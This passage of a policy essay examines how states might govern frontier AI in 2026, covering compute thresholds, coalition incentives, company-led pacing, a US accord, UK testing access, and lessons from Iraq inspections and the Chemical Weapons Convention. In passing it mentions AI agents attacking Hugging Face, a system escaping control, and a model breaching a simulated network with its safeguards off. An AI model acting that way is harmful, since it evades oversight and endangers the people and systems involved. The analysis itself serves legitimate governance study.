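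Better algorithms would also weaken the coalition's control. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can perform those in a week. The treaty bans research into such algorithms, but it binds only its members. MIRI replies that a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That may be right, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top companies and that the critical ones probably number in the hundreds, so even a small group who moved abroad could take much of the knowledge with them.

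The nuclear record is also discouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The draft's standard is that a superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and by that standard the treaty failed four times. A chip coalition would control its technology more tightly than nuclear suppliers did, so it might gain time by doing better for some years.

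### What makes outsiders join

The economist William Nordhaus gave the best-known account of how a small group of countries can get others to join. His article *Climate Clubs* (2015) deals with free-riding, in which each country prefers to let the others pay for cutting emissions. Members of his club agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

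An invented example shows why this can work. Cutting emissions would cost a country $10 billion a year and prevent $30 billion of damage worldwide, but only $1 billion of that at home. The country loses $9 billion by joining, so it stays out, although the world as a whole would gain. Now the club charges a 3% tariff, and the whole cost falls on the country's exporters. If members buy $400 billion of its goods, it loses $12 billion by staying out, and joining becomes cheaper. If they buy only $100 billion, it loses $3 billion and stays out. In general, a country joins when

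cost of the tariff > cost of complying − benefit to itself of complying

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Without penalties, he found no stable coalition that cut emissions more than minimally. With small tariffs, a large, stable coalition formed. The tariffs worked well when the agreed carbon price was low or moderate, but were too weak at $100 a ton, because complying then cost countries more than losing trade would.

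The model assumes that members can see who complies. This is fairly easy with a carbon price and harder with AI, although inspectors would help and the largest data centres are difficult to hide. The model also assumes that punishing outsiders costs members little. A small tariff raises revenue and can leave the country that charges it better off, but a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation. No such rule protects a chip coalition, and China would probably retaliate if it were outside the coalition.

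A deeper difference from climate agreements is that a few countries staying out may do more harm. If most of the world cuts its emissions, most of the benefit remains, but where the danger is a single AI system that escapes control, one outsider may be enough to cause it. The temptation to stay out also grows as others slow down, because the outsider may win the lead they have given up. The comparison with climate holds better for risks that build up more gradually, such as AI-assisted fraud or hacking.

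Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so they would give up little by accepting inspections, and they would lose a lot without access to chips and cloud computing. A club that controls that access would therefore help stop developers from escaping the rules by moving abroad. The United States and China would have to give up far more, and each depends less on what a club of smaller states could withhold. At least one of them, and for MIRI's purposes both, would have to want the rules for reasons other than access to chips and markets.

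### The coalitions proposed in 2026

None of the versions that politicians and company heads put forward in 2026 goes nearly as far as the MIRI draft.

On 17 June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian-les-Bains. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that they called for a coalition led by the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted it to cover access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China, according to a source who spoke to CNBC. Sam Altman of OpenAI described what sounds like a more open arrangement, an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing" and impartial analysis of risks. Nobody publicly said who would inspect the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules. A coalition that controlled access and chips could cut off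 a state that broke the rules, but the other members would find it much harder to discipline an American company if Washington objected. The proposal also came at a bad time, days after Washington's order against Anthropic, when Europeans were worrying about an American "kill switch".

In September, Amodei proposed to begin inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had started to speed up its own development, and that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July could do catastrophic damage once they were more capable. He wanted to slow progress so that safety work could keep up, and thought an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

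1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
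3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. An evaluator who is there every day should notice things that a visiting inspector would miss. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee can see, because both have intellectual property to protect. If friendly evaluators run into this problem, government inspectors from a rival country will too.

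An evaluator can only report and cannot impose penalties. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls for a law that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Washington would impose these penalties on companies in the United States. A joint enforcer would be involved only in the later steps, and Amodei's outline of those steps names no inspector.

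The non-binding, French-led Paris declaration of 9 November would put the non-sensitive results of independent evaluations in a public directory, in a standard format. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement, and reports that Japan's prime minister stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six governments and ten companies among the signatories, and noted that Google and Meta were missing. The Dutch government's list includes a few more governments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that such commitments would never work without regulators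 to follow them up. The declaration also counts against the claim that small groups make deeper rules, since fewer than ten governments signed it at the start and they still agreed only to promises.

Three weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and the public should benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute would draft international standards, and has offered to evaluate companies' models and help other countries. The statement does not give the experts a right of entry or set a penalty for breaches.

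The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus. President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Leaders would not sign the compact until their summit in late November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham himself accepts that the world cannot wait that long to act.

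### A club for safety or for producers?

The states with the most control over chips and models are also home to the companies that profit from them. If these states write the rules, they may favor those companies.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established developers could afford to comply with Amodei's plan, so regulation would eliminate new competitors. Critics can also point to Amodei's own essay, which says that pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead". Safety agreements between competitors carry a real antitrust risk, and Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise companies on limiting it in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. If competitors agree to slow down, customers may get safer products, but they may also get fewer and more expensive ones.

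Anthropic replies that its proposed rules would exempt small companies. They would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would be far below those figures, which answers the claim about new companies fairly well, though a challenger would become subject to the rules just as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders.

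Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from its conduct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the company has made costly choices, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. But he also describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. The same policy can also serve both principle and self-interest. Export controls, for example, cost Anthropic's suppliers some sales but also hold back its Chinese competitors.

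The charge of protectionism is more serious against a coalition of states than against one company's proposal, because a state can shut foreign competitors out of its market. MIRI recommends import bans on outsiders' AI services partly because these services might otherwise undercut the profits of coalition firms. Its concern is that firms at a disadvantage would lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement, but a protectionist would ask for the same ban. Even the MIRI draft, which would stop the leading companies from training better models, would let them keep selling their existing models while nobody else could legally train a rival.

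A coalition could make the charge less plausible by admitting any state that met its terms and by holding its members' companies to the same rules as foreign ones. It could also let other states help set the standards. The Toda Peace Institute proposes giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in writing the rules for testing and reporting. It would leave the power to certify or restrict dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition. Producers would still control the chips but would no longer be alone in judging who should get them.

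## The case for leaving enforcement to national governments

National governments would have to carry out a coalition's penalties. Dutch officials, for example, would refuse an export licence, and American officials would close a data centre. Some people therefore ask what a joint body would add, since the US government already took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026 without needing other countries' votes.

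People favor national enforcement for different reasons. Some object to foreign officials making rules for citizens who can't vote them out. Others expect rivals to refuse inspection, and would put the effort into national regulators and intelligence agencies. Others think joint rules would slow useful work and protect established companies. Better inspection technology might persuade people who doubt that China can be checked, but not those who object on principle to foreign officials making the rules.

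### Washington's position

President Trump said at the UN on 22 September 2026 that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice and would have no part in international control, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Days earlier, he had written that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). The reasons he gave were mostly growth and the race with China, and he said little about accountability to voters.

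Earlier that month, ministers from the Group of 20 (G20) had endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American proposal on how to govern new technologies. In the text, published as the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", limit new regulation to gaps, and weigh what would be lost by delaying a useful technology. They also call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". A Bloomberg report in Business Standard described the principles as a call to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The principles contain no such call, and the ministerial statement issued with them does not mention new regulatory bodies. The phrase may come from American domestic policy, since AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for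 AI 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary, lists innovation "without new regulatory bodies" among that plan's aims.

The principles favour national rules but do not rule out a joint enforcer. Germany, Canada and Australia, all G20 members, signed the Call for an international institution later that month. China endorsed the principles too, so endorsement is poor evidence that governments agree with Trump about joint bodies.

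### Officials whom voters cannot remove

In a democracy, people who live under a rule can usually remove whoever made it. If a board like the IAEA's made the rules, an American voter could help vote out the government holding one of its 35 seats, but would have no influence over the other 34. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, also writes in TheBlaze (2026) that the American Constitution does not bind foreign governments. Czerniawski fears that a multinational regime could import limits on what AI systems may say, and cites European and British laws on online content as a warning.

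This objection is strong against a body that could fine or close a company directly, but much weaker against one that only inspects and reports, because elected governments would have agreed to the inspections and could withdraw. Under Trager's certification plan, each state would write the standards into its own law, so its legislature would keep the final say. The MIRI draft is vulnerable to this objection because most members would have no vote.

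The same principle also counts against leaving everything to Washington, because people abroad who depend on American models can't vote in American elections. TechCentral, a South African technology site, makes this complaint about a proposed American standards body, which would give African governments no say in which models reach their markets. A defender of national control can reply that every country remains free to regulate its own market. Such regulation offers some protection against bad products but doesn't protect a country from an attack from abroad.

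Voters can't always see the rules their national government applies, either, which makes it hard to punish the government for them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's oversight.

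The coming November elections seem to have influenced Trump's position on AI safety. In September he called the existential danger from AI a "hoax", then endorsed outside safety audits less than three weeks later. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) links the change to the elections and cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails. An international board seems unlikely to respond to American voters that quickly.

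### Rivals who will not accept inspection

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". The Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

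Some Americans think an agreement would be a trap for the United States. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that it would bind only the American side, because American courts would make American companies obey while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, and claim that Beijing strongly prefers AI arms control because it intends to cheat. That claim fits poorly with Center's and Sullivan's accounts, in which Beijing showed little interest in limits and was suspicious of anyone who proposed them.

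The two legal systems do differ, though, and that is a good reason to refuse an agreement that relies on each side's word, but a weaker reason to refuse one with inspectors. The same is true of the precedents cited in the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which supports talking to Beijing but opposes enforceable limits. Japan withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but neither agreement had inspectors.

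In October 2026, Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises the government on AI risk, published *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*, an analysis based on interviews with leading negotiators. Jeremie Harris, who founded the firm with his brother Edouard, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped does not yet exist.

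These interviews are useful evidence of what experienced people expect, but such forecasts can go wrong when politics changes. The Senate is an obstacle only to treaties, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on their hotline without one. The Harrises themselves expect an emergency deal between the two leaders after a deadly accident. They want the United States to prepare now, so that it has the means to enforce such a deal. They are much more doubtful about the treaty than about the eventual need for joint limits.

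Martin and Kelly (2026) reply to the pessimists in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing alone. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one state, with higher scores being better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
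|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 8 | 0 |
| This state races | 7 | 4 |

If q is the chance that the rival is holding back, holding back is worth 8q and racing is worth 7q + 4(1 − q), so holding back is better only when q is above 80%. A state that sees a 30% chance of cheating puts q at 70%, so it races, even though both states would be better off if neither raced.

An excellent national regulator can still give a rival state almost no assurance if its government is likely to hide breaches. In the earlier example, a clean report from joint inspectors lowered the state's suspicion of a breach from 30% to about 16%, enough for it to hold back. If the report came instead from the rival's own regulator, with equally skilled inspectors but an 80% chance that their government would suppress any breach they found, suspicion would fall only to about 28%, and the state would still race. Even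 if those inspectors caught every breach, it would fall only to about 26%.

But if a government thinks that racing alone is worth 10 instead of 7, it does better by racing, whatever the other side does, and no inspector can change that. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that Trump wrote that September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds only if governments believe that a lead is worth less than this, for example because a system that escaped control would harm the winner too.

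One argument for relying on intelligence agencies is that they can spy without anyone's permission. Satellites can find large data centres, and a well-placed source may know what a laboratory is training. But satellites can't show whether chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers, and a government that acts on secret evidence will struggle to persuade its allies.

The argument for building up national regulators first is more convincing. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that cooperation needs institutions on both sides that can evaluate models and speak with authority. China divides the work among many agencies, none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier models, while the American review process is voluntary and incomplete. A joint enforcer would currently have few competent counterparts in either country. Strong national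 regulators would help it, so one can accept this argument and still want a joint enforcer later.

### What American companies have promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how the American government would handle oversight at home. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed.

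Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States compares the accord with the agreements that committee makes with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The negotiator notes that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise.

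On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

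Under the accord, an auditor hired by the company would inspect it and report the findings, the company's own board would decide how to respond, and nobody would impose a penalty. The administration could still use its existing powers against a company that ignored its auditor, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its steps may later become law. But a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of China has a reason to go easy on them. Foreign governments know this and would probably discount a clean audit.

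### An American standards body for the world

Some company leaders want a stronger national regulator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its model would be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that American stockbrokers pay for and that polices them under government supervision. AI companies would fund the new body, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats.

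Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the American market. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

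The American market is large enough to matter to most developers. A Chinese company that wants American customers would have to submit its model for testing, much as foreign carmakers must meet American crash standards. But the body would have no power over a company that sells only in China or in other countries that don't require the test. It also couldn't do much about a model whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work. The founder of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, argues that security comes from broad access, and the company published the weights of its latest model. American officials could forbid American firms to offer such a model, but they couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

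Hassabis replies that developers will want to take part because being tested shows that a laboratory matters. That may attract a young company looking for customers abroad, but it is a weak incentive for one whose government suspects the tests are a trap. He has not explained how the body would compel a Chinese developer to submit to testing. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American communications regulator, points out that bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

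*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three former officials and policy researchers, expects even friendly governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist treating an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. It compares the funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article proposes paying for the standards with money from outside the industry and letting companies fund only the shared testing equipment. This would make the body more independent of the companies, though it would still be an American body.

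### The cost of joint rules

Czerniawski shares the worry, raised in The American Conservative, that compliance costs favour established companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue but 20% at a challenger with $100 million, which investors may then decide not to fund. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wants governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm.

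Warnings about AI have been wrong before. Czerniawski recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, though the model now looks primitive. He accepts that the break-ins of 2026 were serious, but thinks companies can deal with them by isolating their test environments and improving their monitoring. He also thinks companies should answer for concrete failures. This approach would work for many harms, but not for those that are too large for any company to pay for or that nobody can undo.

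Most of the cost argument also applies to national rules. The accord's six signatories, all large companies, promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, so established firms could shape an American scheme to their advantage without foreign involvement. A joint enforcer might even lower costs if one test replaced a separate test in every country.

Joint rules are harder to correct than national ones. If France adopts a foolish rule and Canada doesn't, companies and voters can compare the results, and France can repeal the rule in one parliamentary session. If forty governments adopt it together, companies and voters have nothing to compare it with, and any change needs a new negotiation. This matters a great deal in AI, where thresholds go out of date within a few years. It is a reason to limit joint rules to a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave everything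 else to national rules.

### What would change their minds

Cheap remote verification would be most persuasive to people who think inspection is unfeasible. If a rival could use devices on chips to confirm that no large training run was under way, without exposing secrets, much of Jeremie Harris's objection would disappear. Such verification would not persuade a government that values winning above mutual restraint, or anyone who objects to foreign authority in principle.

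A severe incident could change how much governments value a lead in AI. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, says in Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* that concrete steps between the US and China might need "some accident or crisis". Jeremie Harris imagines one in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. A much smaller shock in May 2026, alarm in Washington and Beijing over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, led the White House to explore an emergency channel with China, although it had shown little interest in such talks before.

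But an accident at a Chinese laboratory could just as easily persuade Washington to tighten its export controls. Even if both leaders wanted a deal, they would be negotiating in a crisis, and without tested inspection methods neither could check whether the other had stopped.

Trump's position might change if the United States lost its lead, because he has said that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work. Center estimates that Chinese companies are only a few months behind.

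## Will states let foreign inspectors into their leading companies?

The nearest thing to a foreign inspectorate for AI is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested American models since 2023, often before their release. It has no legal right to see the models, so it relies on developers to volunteer, as the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then the institute had tested more than 30 models. Britain is one of the United States' closest allies and has no major AI developer of its own, so American companies have less to fear from its testers than from almost any other foreigners. Even so, in September 2026 the US government asked two companies to withhold their newest models from the institute.

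### How Britain lost access and got it back

A minister said in the House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release earlier that year. Then, in June, the US imposed export controls that shut out foreign users.

Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to the institute. It was the first Anthropic model the institute had not received before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had it. OpenAI was still cooperating and had just let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

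On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That week Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a senior American official's reasons, which were that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and that "they're American companies". The security reason is sensible, since a model that is good at hacking may find weaknesses in federal computers. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which would mean American testers had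 gone first all along.

The institute certainly missed Mythos 5.1, but it isn't clear how many other models it missed, if any. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to the September launches, but neither company confirmed it, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles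 III, according to NDTV Profit. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

OpenAI, at least, has kept cooperating with AISI so far. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), based on tests of the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours and 18 minutes, and about $50, to break into a simulated company network that the testers had expected to use for months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says the testers had a pre-release version. Testers with only the public version, which has its safeguards on, would have had much more trouble discovering that the model could do this.

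Washington was able to interrupt the testing without a new law. It asked, and Anthropic at least appears to have complied, because a company's home state has many ways to pressure it and Britain has few. A South Korean official had already told MLex in July that American influence over the release of models had caused unease among the leading national AI institutes. If foreign inspectors depend on the home state's permission, the home state can withdraw it at any time. A treaty would make withdrawal riskier, because refusing inspectors would then be a breach that other members could act on, but a government could still refuse.

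### Why inspection looks like espionage

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, points out that each government made a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, and that neither number came from a technical expert.

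The difference between three and seven inspections a year could have mattered. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would have a 28% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. But each extra visit would also take American experts and their instruments to another part of the Soviet Union. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including how the inspections would work, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground.

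The article draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a rival that sees enough to be reassured may also learn about weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when banned and permitted work go on in the same place. A missile silo is large, doesn't move and has one purpose, so a satellite can count silos without revealing much else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector has to go inside a business full of unrelated secrets.

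An AI data centre is easy to spot from outside, like a missile silo, but checking what it is used for requires intrusive inspection, as with a fermenter that could make either medicines or weapons. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected, the traffic between them and the job itself. They could learn from the answers how fast a country can mobilise computing power in a crisis, which buildings do military work and how a developer organises its training. Even a monthly report that no banned run took place could reveal something to a rival that combines it with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements. The rival can also keep the reports and analyse them again with better AI in a few years.

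The article proposes "filterability", which means that the inspected side should be able to separate the fact inspectors need from the information around it, and then check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a capable state.

### The inspectors in Iraq

Sometimes the suspicion is correct. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. At first the commission had no UN budget and depended on donations, especially from Washington, according to an article archived by Global Policy Forum. Governments lent the commission its experts and continued to pay them.

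Gellman (1999) described in the *Washington Post* how American intelligence used the UN weapons inspection commission in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi army. The commission had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and its inspectors originally drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept the army's communications. The commission did not know about the antennas and had no use for the intercepted communications. American officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and had thought discovery unlikely.

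Rolf Ekeus, who led the commission until 1997, did not believe the story. He said Iraqi technicians kept taking the relay stations apart and should have found anything that didn't belong there. But Washington had already admitted to a separate eavesdropping operation, known to the commission's leaders, that targeted Iraq's efforts to hide weapons. Gellman's sources suggested that the inspectors were spying, as Iraq had said for years, and that Iraq was hiding weapons, as the inspectors had said.

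The Arms Control Association wrote in early 1999 that the reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, before the reports appeared and just before American and British bombing, and Iraq refused to let them return. But the reports made it much harder to send the same organisation again. The Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999, and inspectors did not return until November 2002.

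The successor, UNMOVIC, had different rules. Under the plan that the United Nations (2000) published, the UN itself would employ and pay most of the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. An expert paid by a government could join only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval. Governments could give the inspectors intelligence but get none in return. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* quotes the requirement that the flow be "one-way only". The money came from a small share of Iraq's oil exports, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. Oil money had also funded the old commission in its last years, so the bigger change was who employed the inspectors.

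The inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003, and American search teams found no stockpiles either. The new rules made it harder for Iraq to dismiss the inspectors as American spies, but they did not persuade the United States to trust a report that found no stockpiles.

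An AI inspectorate would have trouble following these rules because the experts it needs can earn far more elsewhere. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that can't pay such salaries has to borrow people from governments or companies, as the commission in Iraq did. It would also need people to build its cameras and network taps. Most of those who could do this well are probably American or Chinese, so a careful host would insist on taking every device apart.

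### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a remarkable right. Any of them can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, including a private company's. This is how it would go:

1. The accuser names the site and the suspected breach.
2. The convention's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes the votes of three quarters of its members. The accused state has no right to refuse.
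3. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
4. Within 36 hours of their arrival, the host takes them to the edge of the site, where they can watch what leaves.
5. The two sides negotiate over what the inspectors will see inside. They must get in within 108 hours of arriving, and then have up to 84 hours to look around.

The negotiation in the last step follows the rules of managed access, which let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or limit their instruments to reporting whether a banned chemical is present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

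The voting rule makes an inspection much harder to block than it would be under MIRI's draft treaty, which would let either the United States or China veto one. Yet no government has requested an inspection under the existing rule in 29 years.

Governments have held back from requesting inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention even when they were sure that another country had cheated. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the convention's inspectors to identify the chemical, but did not ask them to search a Russian site. The United States has formally accused Russia and Iran of breaching the convention but has never requested an inspection of either. Nobody requested one of Syria, even when it went on using chemical weapons after joining. The threat of inspectors arriving anywhere within days may still have deterred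 some governments from building a secret weapons plant, but nobody would ever hear of those cases.

Fear of the consequences explains these cases better. The accused can demand an inspection in return, at whichever site the accuser would least like foreigners to see. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and its accusation may be wrong or appear wrong. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that a site is hiding a breach, and that inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding it after the host has had five days to clean up. The inspection has a 30% chance of finding a breach. If it finds nothing, the accuser should still think there is a 43% chance of one, but the accused will say publicly that the inspectors have cleared it.

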